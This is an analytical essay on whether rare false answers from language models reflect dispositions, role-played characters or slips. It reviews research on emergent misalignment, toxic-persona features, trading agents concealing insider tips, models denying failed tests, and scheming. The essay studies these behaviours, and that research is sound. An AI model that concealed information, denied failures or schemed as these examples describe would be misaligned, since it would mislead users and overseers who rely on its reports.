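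Later researchers still treat traits as measurable, but have found that they depend heavily on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) covers nine models, eleven traits and five deployment contexts, and every model changed rank on at least one trait. The particular pairing of model and context accounted for about 20% of the variation in average scores, though the figure was 41% for anger and 9% for surprise. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed roughly 9,000 runs by six agents on software tasks. Some agents behaved consistently when repeating a task but had no stable strategy across tasks. Similarly, a steady 1% lapse rate on one question may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

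According to *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), questionnaires adapted from human psychology can measure a model's personality reliably under suitable conditions, but they do not test whether a deployed agent keeps to a specified profile in varied situations. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which researchers trained models towards one behaviour, such as naming owls as a favourite animal, and counted how often it and an untrained behaviour appeared in ten responses for each of ten random seeds. This works for common behaviours, but a behaviour with a probability of 1% would be absent from 100 responses about 37% of the time.

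### Whether every model would have every vice

If a probability of 1% is enough for a disposition, a critic can ask why one in a billion is not. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples without truncation could produce any text. Every model would then have every vice and every virtue, and calling a model dishonest would no longer distinguish it from any other. Ordinary objects raise the same problem. Vetter quotes John Hawthorne's remark that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways, yet nobody would say that plates are disposed to do so.

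A minimum probability would exclude both the plate and the arson confession, but it is hard to say what it should be. Vetter's examples of real dispositions manifest in anywhere from 70% to less than 1% of cases. The minimum also depends on the stakes, since a chance of one in a million is negligible for a misplaced comma but perhaps not for a false report about a drug dose. It must also apply to kinds of answer rather than exact texts. Any one long text is very improbable, so a minimum for exact texts would imply that a model has no disposition to write any of the long texts it produces.

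As with the glass in the cupboard, checking whether this falsehood is more probable than comparable ones works better than applying a fixed limit. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with reading raw scores without a comparison, which they call the logit conflation problem. A token's logit combines its relevance to the prompt with influences unrelated to the prompt, such as fluency. "No" is a fluent way to begin an answer, so part of its 1% might be there whatever the log contained.

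A suitable baseline for the test-log example is the same question asked about a log in which every test passed. If the model falsely reports a failure in 1% of draws, its denials look like part of a general tendency to make errors. If it falsely reports one only once in ten thousand draws, the extra denials need another explanation. Shkolnikov recommends a similar comparison for the trading agent, between how often it denies a trade that took place and how often it admits to one that did not. Both answers are false, but only the denial protects the agent's gains.

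Researchers can also distinguish a plausible lie from nonsense. One scale in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives 9 to a deceiving lie, 6 to a less deceiving one, 3 to gibberish and 0 to a correct answer. These categories are useful, but an average score doesn't show which of them occurred. A mean of 0.03 could come from gibberish in 1% of answers or from deceiving lies in a third of 1%.

Sensitivity to circumstances is stronger evidence of a disposition. Shkolnikov had Gemma and Qwen play a trading agent and varied whether the manager who received the report already knew about the insider tip. When she did not know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. A sampler that only receives scores could not produce this difference by itself. The difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively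 framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. In an exploratory comparison, an instruction to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment forfeited the gains. So the scores depend on what the manager knows, but not as they would if the model were simply calculating the agent's advantage. These shifts are also much larger than a 1% lapse, and the probability of a rare denial might not change in the same way.

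Requiring such sensitivity of every disposition would be too strict. Manley and Wasserman describe a man who talks when happy or sad, in company or alone. He is disposed to talk even though no particular situation prompts him to. A model that denied failed tests 1% of the time regardless of the stakes could likewise be disposed to deny them, and only a comparison with its other falsehoods would distinguish it from a generally unreliable model. The arson confession meets neither criterion. In an ordinary conversation about software, it is no more probable than countless other irrelevant texts, and changing what the user knows about the failed test does not particularly raise its probability.

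### The model and its settings

Even a lapse that passes these tests has no single rate, because the chance of the false "No" changes with the temperature. Peirce placed the propensity in the die, whereas Popper placed it in the whole arrangement for throwing it. Popper's view suits language models better, because the weights produce an answer only as part of an arrangement that includes the input and the rule for choosing tokens.

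Many philosophers would resist this, since they hold that a thing's dispositions depend only on its own make-up and the laws of nature. Two copies of the same weights would then have the same disposition to lapse, even if one ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the other at 2. In Sydney Shoemaker's well-known counterexample, a key loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. One response is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition.

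The same response works for a model. The weights have a disposition to deny the failure in 1% of draws at T = 1 without truncation, and they keep that disposition when a company runs them at other settings. The weights determine how the rate varies with temperature, so any single rate depends on both the weights and the settings. If a company lowers the temperature, false denials become rarer, and its product becomes more truthful even though the model hasn't changed.

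Truncation resembles the packing around a fragile glass, which philosophers call a mask. On the usual view, the packed glass is still fragile, and by analogy top-p hides a tendency to lapse without removing it. Choi, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, replies that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Choi's description is the useful one for customers of a service with fixed settings, because they can't turn truncation off. People who download the weights and choose their own settings have more reason to care about the underlying tendency.

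Sampling settings also matter during training, because the policy gradient averages over answers sampled at the settings the developers use. If those settings exclude the false "No", graders never penalize it, and it may keep a probability that training without truncation would have reduced. A company that later loosened the truncation could see lapses that never appeared in training or tests.

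## The view that a lapse comes from one of many characters

Some researchers think a language model's answers come from many characters. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people can continue a text in the voice of a candid engineer or an evasive one. These researchers object to saying that a model has a 1% disposition to deny failed tests, because that treats all its answers as coming from one speaker. In the test-log example, ninety-nine draws would continue the conversation as a candid assistant would, and one as an evasive assistant would. On this view, the false answer came from the evasive character, so the candid one did not lapse.

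### Role play and simulacra

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out this view in detail. It describes a chatbot as a base model, one that has had only pretraining, continuing a script. The script opens with hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model produces what such an assistant would plausibly say next. The growing conversation adds to this short description of the assistant and can outweigh it. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot coaxed it into threatening blackmail and declaring love.

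Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied one role in advance, because the model never commits to a single role. Following a 2022 forum essay by a writer known as Janus, they call the model and its sampler a "simulator" and the characters "simulacra". At any point many characters fit the text so far, and the model's probabilities reflect a distribution over all of them. Each sampled word makes some characters more likely and others less so. The researchers don't claim that the characters exist as separate parts inside the network.

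They also argue that a base model has no true voice behind the characters it plays. When a user tricks a chatbot into being abusive, this shows that the model can play an abusive character, but it doesn't reveal a hidden self. By the same reasoning, neither the lapse nor the ninety-nine truthful answers reveal an underlying self, whether dishonest or honest.

Their main illustration is the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person in the first role chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot doesn't. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer shrinks the set of objects that are still possible. If the other player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits, perhaps a key. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a coin, which fits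 equally well. That could not happen if it had chosen the key at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the character is like the object, because the conversation narrows the possibilities but the model never picks one.

### The regeneration test

People say false things because they are mistaken, want to deceive, or make things up without much thought. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot can literally do only the last of these, but it can play a character who is mistaken or deceitful. They propose generating the answer again to tell these cases apart.

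If the model is making things up, its repeated answers will differ widely in meaning, but if it is playing an honest character with wrong information, it will keep giving the same false answer. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would repeatedly name France as the champions. A deceitful character may also repeat itself, but its falsehoods should depend on what the listener knows. A model prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth would, if it were good at deceiving, lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Anyone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can therefore expose the deception.

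The test suits falsehoods that a model tells most of the time. After a lapse, the model usually tells the truth when it answers again. The lapse is therefore unlikely to come from an honest character with wrong information, which would have repeated the error. But answering again doesn't distinguish a deceitful character from a careless one, since a yes-or-no question has only one false answer. Varying the listener's knowledge could distinguish them in principle, and Shkolnikov did something similar with the trading agent's manager by comparing scores. A researcher who could only count answers would need nearly 5,000 draws per listener for a good chance of detecting a drop in the lapse rate from 1% to 0.5%.

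The result also depends on where regeneration starts. Regenerating only the latest reply leaves the earlier ones in place, along with any character they have established. A falsehood that recurs in the regenerated reply may not appear in a new conversation.

### Lies that cluster

The view has a simple mathematical form:

P(lie) = Σ_c P(c) P(lie | c)

P(c) is the probability that the model continues in the voice of character c, P(lie | c) is the probability that this character lies, and the sum runs over all characters. All the probabilities are for one fixed input. *R$^2$A* (2026) describes a model's behaviour in nearly the same way, as selecting a persona and then realising it, and notes that the two steps do not require separate modules in the network.

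The formula by itself rules out nothing, because a lapse rate of 1% could come from one character that lies 1% of the time or from a habitual liar that appears in 1% of draws. It yields predictions only if a character lasts longer than one answer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. If characters do persist, lies should come in clusters.

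Suppose two models each lie on 2% of answers, and each has 1,000 conversations of five questions. In one model every answer has its own 2% chance of being a lie. In the other, a character that always lies takes over 2% of conversations, and an honest one handles the rest. On average, the counts are as follows:

| In 1,000 conversations | Independent lies | A lying character |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 100 | 100 |
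| Conversations with at least one lie | 96 | 20 |
| Conversations with exactly one lie | 92 | 0 |
| Conversations with five lies | 0 | 20 |
| Chance of a lie right after a lie | 2% | 100% |

The figure of 96 comes from 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%. A test that asks one question per conversation would not reveal a difference between these models, but their users would notice one. If the lies are independent, a user who doubts an answer can ask a related question and will probably get the truth, whereas if they come from a lying character, the user would have to start a new conversation.

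Less extreme characters produce weaker clusters. Suppose 98% of the weight is on a mostly honest character that lies 1% of the time, and 2% is on a shifty one that lies half the time. The overall rate of lying is again about 2%. After one lie, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the shifty character from 2% to about 50%, and the chance that the next answer is also a lie rises to about 26%. Each sampled answer can narrow the distribution over characters in this way. But clusters alone would not prove the view, because a model may also stick to a falsehood to stay consistent with the earlier text.

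*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which compares models' reports about themselves with their behaviour, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the two had a correlation of 0.47 within one session and about zero across separate sessions. This pattern would be expected if each session had its own character, but also if models merely stayed consistent with what they had already written. If a persona governed both report and behaviour, giving the models personas should have restored the link between sessions, but it raised the correlation only to 0.09.

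### How training changes the mixture

Shanahan and colleagues were explicitly writing about base models. They were unsure how far the role-play picture still applies after reinforcement learning, and thought the distinction between simulator and character might begin to break down. Commercial chatbots go through a great deal of post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), post-training aims for a single consistent voice and removes much of a base model's flexibility to adopt whatever personality suits the context.

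Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, extended the view to such chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that users mainly talk to a character called the Assistant, which post-training refines from the many characters the model learned in pretraining. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If developers reward a certain reply, characters who would give that reply gain weight and the others lose it. In the paper's formal statement, the result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so chance and context still affect which version appears in a given run. A lapse could then come from a less honest version that kept a little weight.

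This account and the disposition view predict different effects of training. Training against the denial of failed tests might change little else if the denial were an isolated habit, but if it came from a dishonest character, the training would lower that character's weight and should make lies on other subjects rarer too. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which training could have the opposite effect. A developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential could train it to reply either that it has no instructions or that it can't reveal them. They expect that rewarding the first reply, which is false, would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

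There is some support for such spillover. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. They could also predict whether an answer would be truthful from the network's internal activity before the model generated the answer. Because that activity is fixed before the draw, it can help identify questions a model is likely to answer falsely, but it can't be used to predict which draw will be false.

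Researchers have also looked for characters inside networks. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity that control character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the activity that goes with many roles and finds that the main direction of variation roughly separates the default Assistant from the rest. Marks and colleagues add that this direction already exists before post-training, and that some conversations, including emotional ones, can move a model away from the Assistant's end.

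However, some of the characters a model can play may not be personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that many of them may lack a stable, recognisable profile. A liar who appears only for a single "No" would be a doubtful example of a persona.

Marks and colleagues discuss a failure that looks even less like the behavior of a character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the answer was yes, began its answer by saying no, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this with simple sums. The researchers' best guess is that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who is knowledgeable and one who says "No" to questions that look like tricks. Some lapses may likewise happen because the model is playing an honest character badly, rather than because it is playing a dishonest one.

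### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence for the view comes from models that researchers have deliberately altered. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world when the subject was unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what developers and users want.

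The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives rates of about 2% to 5% after training on insecure code, compared with zero for the original model, though the interval around the highest estimate runs from 0 to 15%. So even these models usually gave acceptable answers, and their bad answers look much like lapses.

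Marks and colleagues argue that a person who slips flaws into someone's code without saying so is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. On their account, training on such code gives weight to characters of those kinds, who also behave badly on other subjects. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, deception rose by 23 percentage points, the largest increase on any of their six benchmarks. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that dishonest behaviour can appear when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data is misaligned.

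Schreiber and Goldstein also tested twelve open-weight models, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. In most of the affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the training was meant to teach.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activity into about 2.1 million features, and compared these before and after fine-tuning. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment, and the strongest represented what the team called a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Marks and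 colleagues point out that in ordinary text the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The OpenAI team also rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, and the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

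These experiments are good evidence that networks represent kinds of character and that these representations affect behaviour. But the experiments change the network or its activity, which raises or lowers the rate of bad answers across all draws. An ordinary lapse involves no such change, so any difference in character between a true answer and a false one must begin with the draw.

### Whether there is one bad character

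If fine-tuning shifted weight to one malicious character, a model's descriptions of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, the model described itself as more like a misaligned AI than an aligned one in at least 96% of trials. After training on insecure code, legal advice or security advice, it chose the aligned description every time, although it also gave harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14% if it was very harmful.

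A deceitful character would also deny being misaligned, so these denials do not refute the view. But a simple mixture does not easily explain why they are so uniform. The insecure-code model answered each of 350 questions ten times and gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, so at least 6.5% of its answers were harmful. If those answers came from a character as open about itself as the one in the financial-advice model, that character should have appeared in about ten of the 150 self-descriptions, but it appeared in none.

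A character that gives dangerous advice is evidently not always much more dishonest than the model's usual one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. Its honesty score on the MASK benchmark changed much less, falling from 56% to 46%.

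The weights on characters also change with the input. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that adding coding-related text to the input can trigger misalignment in a GPT-4o model whose training included insecure code. These results fit the formula if P(c) can vary with the input, but a view that allows any weights for any input is hard to test.

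*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a partly different explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, models that answered questionnaires in an assigned role chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when they were asked the same question again in that role. This added variation means that some odd answers come from blurred characters rather than from a distinct bad one.

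### The secret-choice experiment

The game of 20 questions helps show whether a character can be in place before the model has written anything to reveal it. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten numbers or ten named things, told them to choose one secretly, and had a second model ask yes-or-no questions. After each turn they copied the conversation and asked, in the copy only, which item the model had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things. It changed at least once in every game, although the model's answers to the yes-or-no questions did not contradict one another. Random sampling did not cause the changes, since GPT-4o ran at temperature 0. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's hidden goal had drifted.

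Shkolnikov thinks there was no hidden goal to drift. To show this, he gave Gemma and Qwen ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test software wrote the "DONE" itself, so every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the instructions instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, about 99.9% of the probability went to that option. When he asked for the number listed under the chosen option, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. He also let the sampler pick an option and wrote the result into the conversation, and the models then kept to it in about 99% of branches. Under repeated questioning, the answers drifted as they had in Luo and colleagues' games when the text contained no choice, but hardly drifted when it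 did.

If characters work like secret options, a conversation has no liar in it until some word distinguishes it from the other conversations. In the five-question example, the model therefore can't draw a liar at the outset and keep it hidden until the questions begin. The character has to be selected in the first answer and carried forward in the text. A model that reasons before answering could select the character during its reasoning. Shanahan and colleagues likewise noted that a chatbot could commit to an object in 20 questions by recording it in a hidden monologue.

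Conversations can also favour different characters from the start because their inputs differ, for example if one user is hostile and another friendly. Lies would then cluster by conversation even without random sampling. But differences in input would not explain why the same input yields the truth on one draw and a lie on the next.

The experiment does not show that models have characters, because a model without any would also spread its answers over ten options and keep to a choice once it was in the text. The 99% figure also does not measure how reliably a model that had told a lie would go on answering as a liar. "Option 8" states the whole choice, whereas a false "No" could come from a liar, a careless reader or someone who misunderstood the question, and each would answer the next question differently.

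## The view that a lapse is unlike a human moral slip

A fourth view holds that a model's rare false answer differs from a lie told by a normally honest person. The person's lie can reveal a motive or a lack of self-control. On this view, a model's lapse would reveal neither, even if the false answer has a real and stable probability, so there is no good answer to the question of why the model lapsed.

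In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends a general version of this view, arguing that only an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard it as its own can be morally responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives another person meets this condition, unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Keshet argues that language models don't meet it, for two reasons. Their outputs, like a thermometer reading, have meaning only for the people who read them. Drawing a token also involves no weighing of alternatives, so randomness makes an answer unpredictable without making the model its author.

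This argument applies equally to the ninety-nine truthful answers, so it gives no reason to treat the lapse as special. It also depends on the disputed premise that nothing a language model produces has meaning for the model. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning. A closer comparison has to start with the ways people lapse.

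### Slips

Philosophers mostly discuss mistakes that begin in a person's attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. For example, a traveller boards the wrong plane because she believes it is going to London, England, when it is going to London, Ontario. In *Agency and Mistakes*, Amaya contrasts these with performance mistakes, in which nothing is wrong with the person's attitudes but the person fails to turn them into action.

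Amaya's main example adapts a story by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone decides in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch. At noon she sees a good deal on a meal that comes with a soda, and orders it without remembering the milkshake. Or she leaves the office still thinking about work and walks out of habit to her usual salad bar. In both cases, she has not changed her mind and has no false belief that would explain what she did.

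In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya defines a slip as an action contrary to the intention that governs it. The person is able to do what she intends, and she can usually correct the mistake without effort once she notices it. Calling a partner by a child's name is a slip, but a tic is not, because noticing a tic doesn't stop it.

A lapse has some of these features. The model that denies the failed test can report it, and does so almost every time someone asks again. The false answer is as fluent as the true one. If the ranking of the scores counts as the model's preference, as Shkolnikov proposes, "No" also goes against that preference. Amaya recounts that Hilary Putnam similarly compared human thinking to the operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and slips of the tongue to accidents in its printing device.

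The comparison is weaker on intention. A driver who heads for her old address by mistake still intends to go home, and that intention keeps her driving. In the test-log example, the only thing that could count as an intention before the draw is the set of scores, which favour "Yes" but leave "No" a chance. A model that first writes out its reasoning is more like the driver. If it writes that it will report the failure and then answers "No", the answer contradicts a plan already in the text.

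Slips also follow patterns. In January people write last year's date on cheques. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya uses such patterns to argue that slips are not chance glitches, and examines the 2009 killing of Oscar Grant. Johannes Mehserle, a police officer in Oakland, California, warned Grant that he would use his taser, then drew his gun and shot him. The defence said that Mehserle's hand went to the wrong holster because he had practised for many hours with the gun and only a few with the taser. At least nine such confusions became known in the United States between 2001 and 2009.

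The random number behind a lapse has no history of this kind, but the probabilities the sampler uses do. A model is far more likely to answer "No" than "Tuesday" because it has learned from people who answer such questions and sometimes deny that anything went wrong. Training therefore helps explain which false answers the model might give, much as practice explains which holster the officer reached for. It doesn't explain why the model gave a false answer on a particular occasion, whereas the timing of a human slip often has an explanation, such as distraction.

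If a lapse were a slip, it would not be a lie. A nurse who out of habit says "nothing to report" at the end of a shift, when there was something to report, says something false without meaning to deceive anyone. People may still hold the nurse responsible. A court convicted Mehserle of manslaughter even though, on Amaya's reading of the evidence, he did not intend to shoot. Amaya adds that slips can reflect on the institutions that trained people into their habits. For a language model, that institution would be the developer. Keshet likewise assigns responsibility to the people who design, deploy and use these systems.

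### Hidden motives

Sigmund Freud thought slips were much more revealing than this. He held that they came from motives too threatening for the person to face, and he complained about explanations that blamed glitches in the brain's machinery. A Freudian reading of the test-log example would treat the rare "No" as a sign of a wish to deceive that training has suppressed. This reading is somewhat plausible on the surface, because post-training can make an answer rare without removing it.

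Freud's critics, especially the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, objected that the evidence for such motives is weak. Often the slip itself is the only sign of the supposed motive. Amaya makes a similar point about the missed milkshake. A sudden desire for salad would explain why the woman ended up at the salad bar, but so would her known habit of eating there, which tends to take over when she is distracted.

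The same standard applies to a model. A hidden motive to cover up failures should make denials more likely in other cases too, such as crashed programs and missed deadlines, especially when a denial would be advantageous. A single false "No" is no evidence of this. But researchers are better placed than Freud was, because they can change the circumstances, ask again and read the scores. Shkolnikov's trading-agent tests used this method, and the scores changed depending on what the manager knew, so the search for something like a motive is not hopeless.

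Amaya discusses a more recent account by Roy Sorensen, which explains slips by shallow beliefs and desires that happen to conflict with a person's more reflective ones, rather than by repressed motives. This account would fit a model that gives a false answer immediately and the true one after reasoning at length. But Amaya considers such accounts ad hoc, because they tend to posit whatever attitude would make sense of the mistake. The same objection would apply to explaining each of a model's false answers by a shallow belief and each true one by a deep belief.

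### Weakness of will

In an ordinary moral lapse, a person usually acts against her own better judgment, rather than making a slip or acting from a hidden motive. For example, she knows that she ought to admit a mistake, but she is afraid to and says that everything went well. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, the Greek word for a lack of self-control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have mostly studied single actions of this kind, rather than weakness as a character trait.

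Plato's Socrates held that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open will continue on a worse one. On his account, someone who lies must at that moment think that lying is best. Most later philosophers accept that people do act against their better judgment, but disagree about whether this is the same as weakness of will. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) discusses Richard Holton's alternative view that the central cases of weakness of will are those in which a person abandons an intention when she should not have. On this view, if she has resolved to tell her manager about a mistake and loses her nerve at the office door, she is weak-willed even if she has by then persuaded herself that silence is best. *What in the world is weakness of will?* accepts the distinction between weakness of will and acting against one's better judgment, but disputes Holton's claim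 that only broken resolutions match the everyday idea of weakness of will.

On either account, the weak-willed person has a judgment or resolution and something that pulls against it. The pull can even be towards honesty. In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, Schlosser imagines Alice, who judges that she ought to lie, perhaps because lying would have better consequences. Her character and upbringing incline her to tell the truth, and she does, so she has a motive even though she acts against her judgment.

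The random draw in the test-log example supplies no such pull, since the random number doesn't favour either answer. Any pull towards "No" must be in the scores, for example because graders rewarded reassuring reports. It would then also be present in the ninety-nine runs where the model told the truth. A researcher looking for weakness of will in a model should therefore add a temptation and see whether the probabilities shift. If the shift is large enough to change which answer ranks first, it should also be detectable without random sampling.

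### The Akrasia Benchmark

Yang (2025) tried to measure something close to this in *The Seeds of Scheming*. Yang suspects that many small failures of self-control may add up to behaviour that looks like scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. The paper's Akrasia Benchmark tests for such failures with 132 questions about established facts, simple arithmetic and popular misconceptions.

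A model first answers each question in its plain form. Later versions reword the question, put it after about 250 tokens of filler text, or add a temptation to answer wrongly. The temptation may be social proof ("Many people say it's London"), a wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a negated question such as "It's not Paris, is it?". Yang leaves out questions that the model got wrong in their plain form. An "akratic slip" is a wrong answer to a later version of any remaining question.

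Yang used four decoding methods. The first three were greedy decoding, sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. The fourth drew five answers at the same settings as the third and favoured those that agreed with the model's original answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct under greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.7.

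| Model | Temperature | Reworded | After filler | All temptations | Social proof | Wrong option | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 95 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 100 | 99 | 86 | 99 | 83 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 100 | 99 | 83 | 99 | 80 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 91 |
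| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 90 |

The drop under temptation also appears under greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain it. For Llama, the drop from the reworded to the tempting questions is 14 percentage points at temperature 0, and random sampling adds only 3 more, or about four of the 132 questions. Like MASK, the benchmark therefore mainly measures how models respond to a changed prompt, not how often they lapse.

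The results also don't fit weakness of will very well. Social proof, the condition most like a human temptation, had almost no effect on these three models. Llama did worst on the negated questions, which are confusing in themselves, since a reply of "No" to "It's not Paris, is it?" could mean that it isn't Paris or that the speaker is wrong to doubt it. Across Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, resistance to social proof tended to improve with size, but performance on the negated questions declined slightly. Yang suggests that larger models may read too much into a question, which would be a failure of interpretation rather than of self-control.

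The test also doesn't show that a model judged one answer to be better while giving another. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, uses a stricter definition, on which an agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something and, at the same time, believes that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. A model that says "Paris" to one prompt and "London" to another may simply have changed its answer.

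Agolli thinks an AI agent could meet this definition. In one example, an agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then wrongly warns that such investigations are usually defective. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that keeping it can be a sign of competence rather than weakness if the process that retains conclusions has access to information that the self-assessment lacks. Agolli also discusses the open question of whether the conflicting states belong to a single agent.

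Yang's second piece of evidence is that eleven leading models, when asked, said that scheming is not the best course of action, all things considered, although some of them had schemed in earlier tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. This is closer to the philosophical idea of weakness of will, because it compares a general judgment with conduct. But only four of the eleven were in the earlier study, and the judgment and the conduct came from separate conversations. A person who says in the morning that lying is wrong and then lies in the afternoon might be weak-willed, but she might also be a hypocrite or have changed her mind.

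Yang calls the method "way too simplistic" and presents it as a first attempt. In a better experiment, the model would first write that it ought to report the failed test. The experimenter would then measure, in the same conversation, how likely the model is to deny the failure with and without a reason to do so. If the reason made denial more likely, the result would at least have the structure of weakness of will. So far the benchmark shows that some models are easily led, which is not enough to justify the label "akrasia".

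### Training on false reasoning

A lie also differs from a mistake in what it suggests about the rest of a person's conduct. In 2026 two researchers tested whether the same holds for models by training one on its own false conclusions and checking whether it became dishonest about other things. They suspected that current models often behave dishonestly without any coherent motive to deceive. For example, models oversell their work or claim to have finished before they have, but they don't usually cover this up afterward as a person might.

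The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to reason about each author's gender and then give an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, sometimes after reasoning that supported the other answer. They then trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on its wrong ones. In a second version, they trained both groups on the 284 correct answers but reversed the final word for one group, so that its examples had the same reasoning but a false conclusion.

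The main test was a set of 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese state censors. Training changed the model's answers about equally whether the conclusions were true or false. In four of the trained versions, answers that adopted the Chinese Communist Party's framing became about 14 percentage points less common. Evasive answers were equally common after training with true conclusions and with false ones. The pattern held in a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and other training methods also produced no clear difference between true and false conclusions.

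One explanation is that the model had learned a wrong answer without treating it as a lie. The researchers therefore looked for false answers that contradicted information the model already had. They drew sixteen answers for each post and found 34 "compelling false" answers, which argued persuasively for the wrong gender. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The probe recovered the author's true gender in 74% of these cases.

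Training on these answers had a slightly stronger effect. Of the four versions compared, it produced the most dishonest answers on the censorship questions, and it was the only one that made the party's framing more common. But it made no difference on the MASK benchmark. Telling the model during training that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

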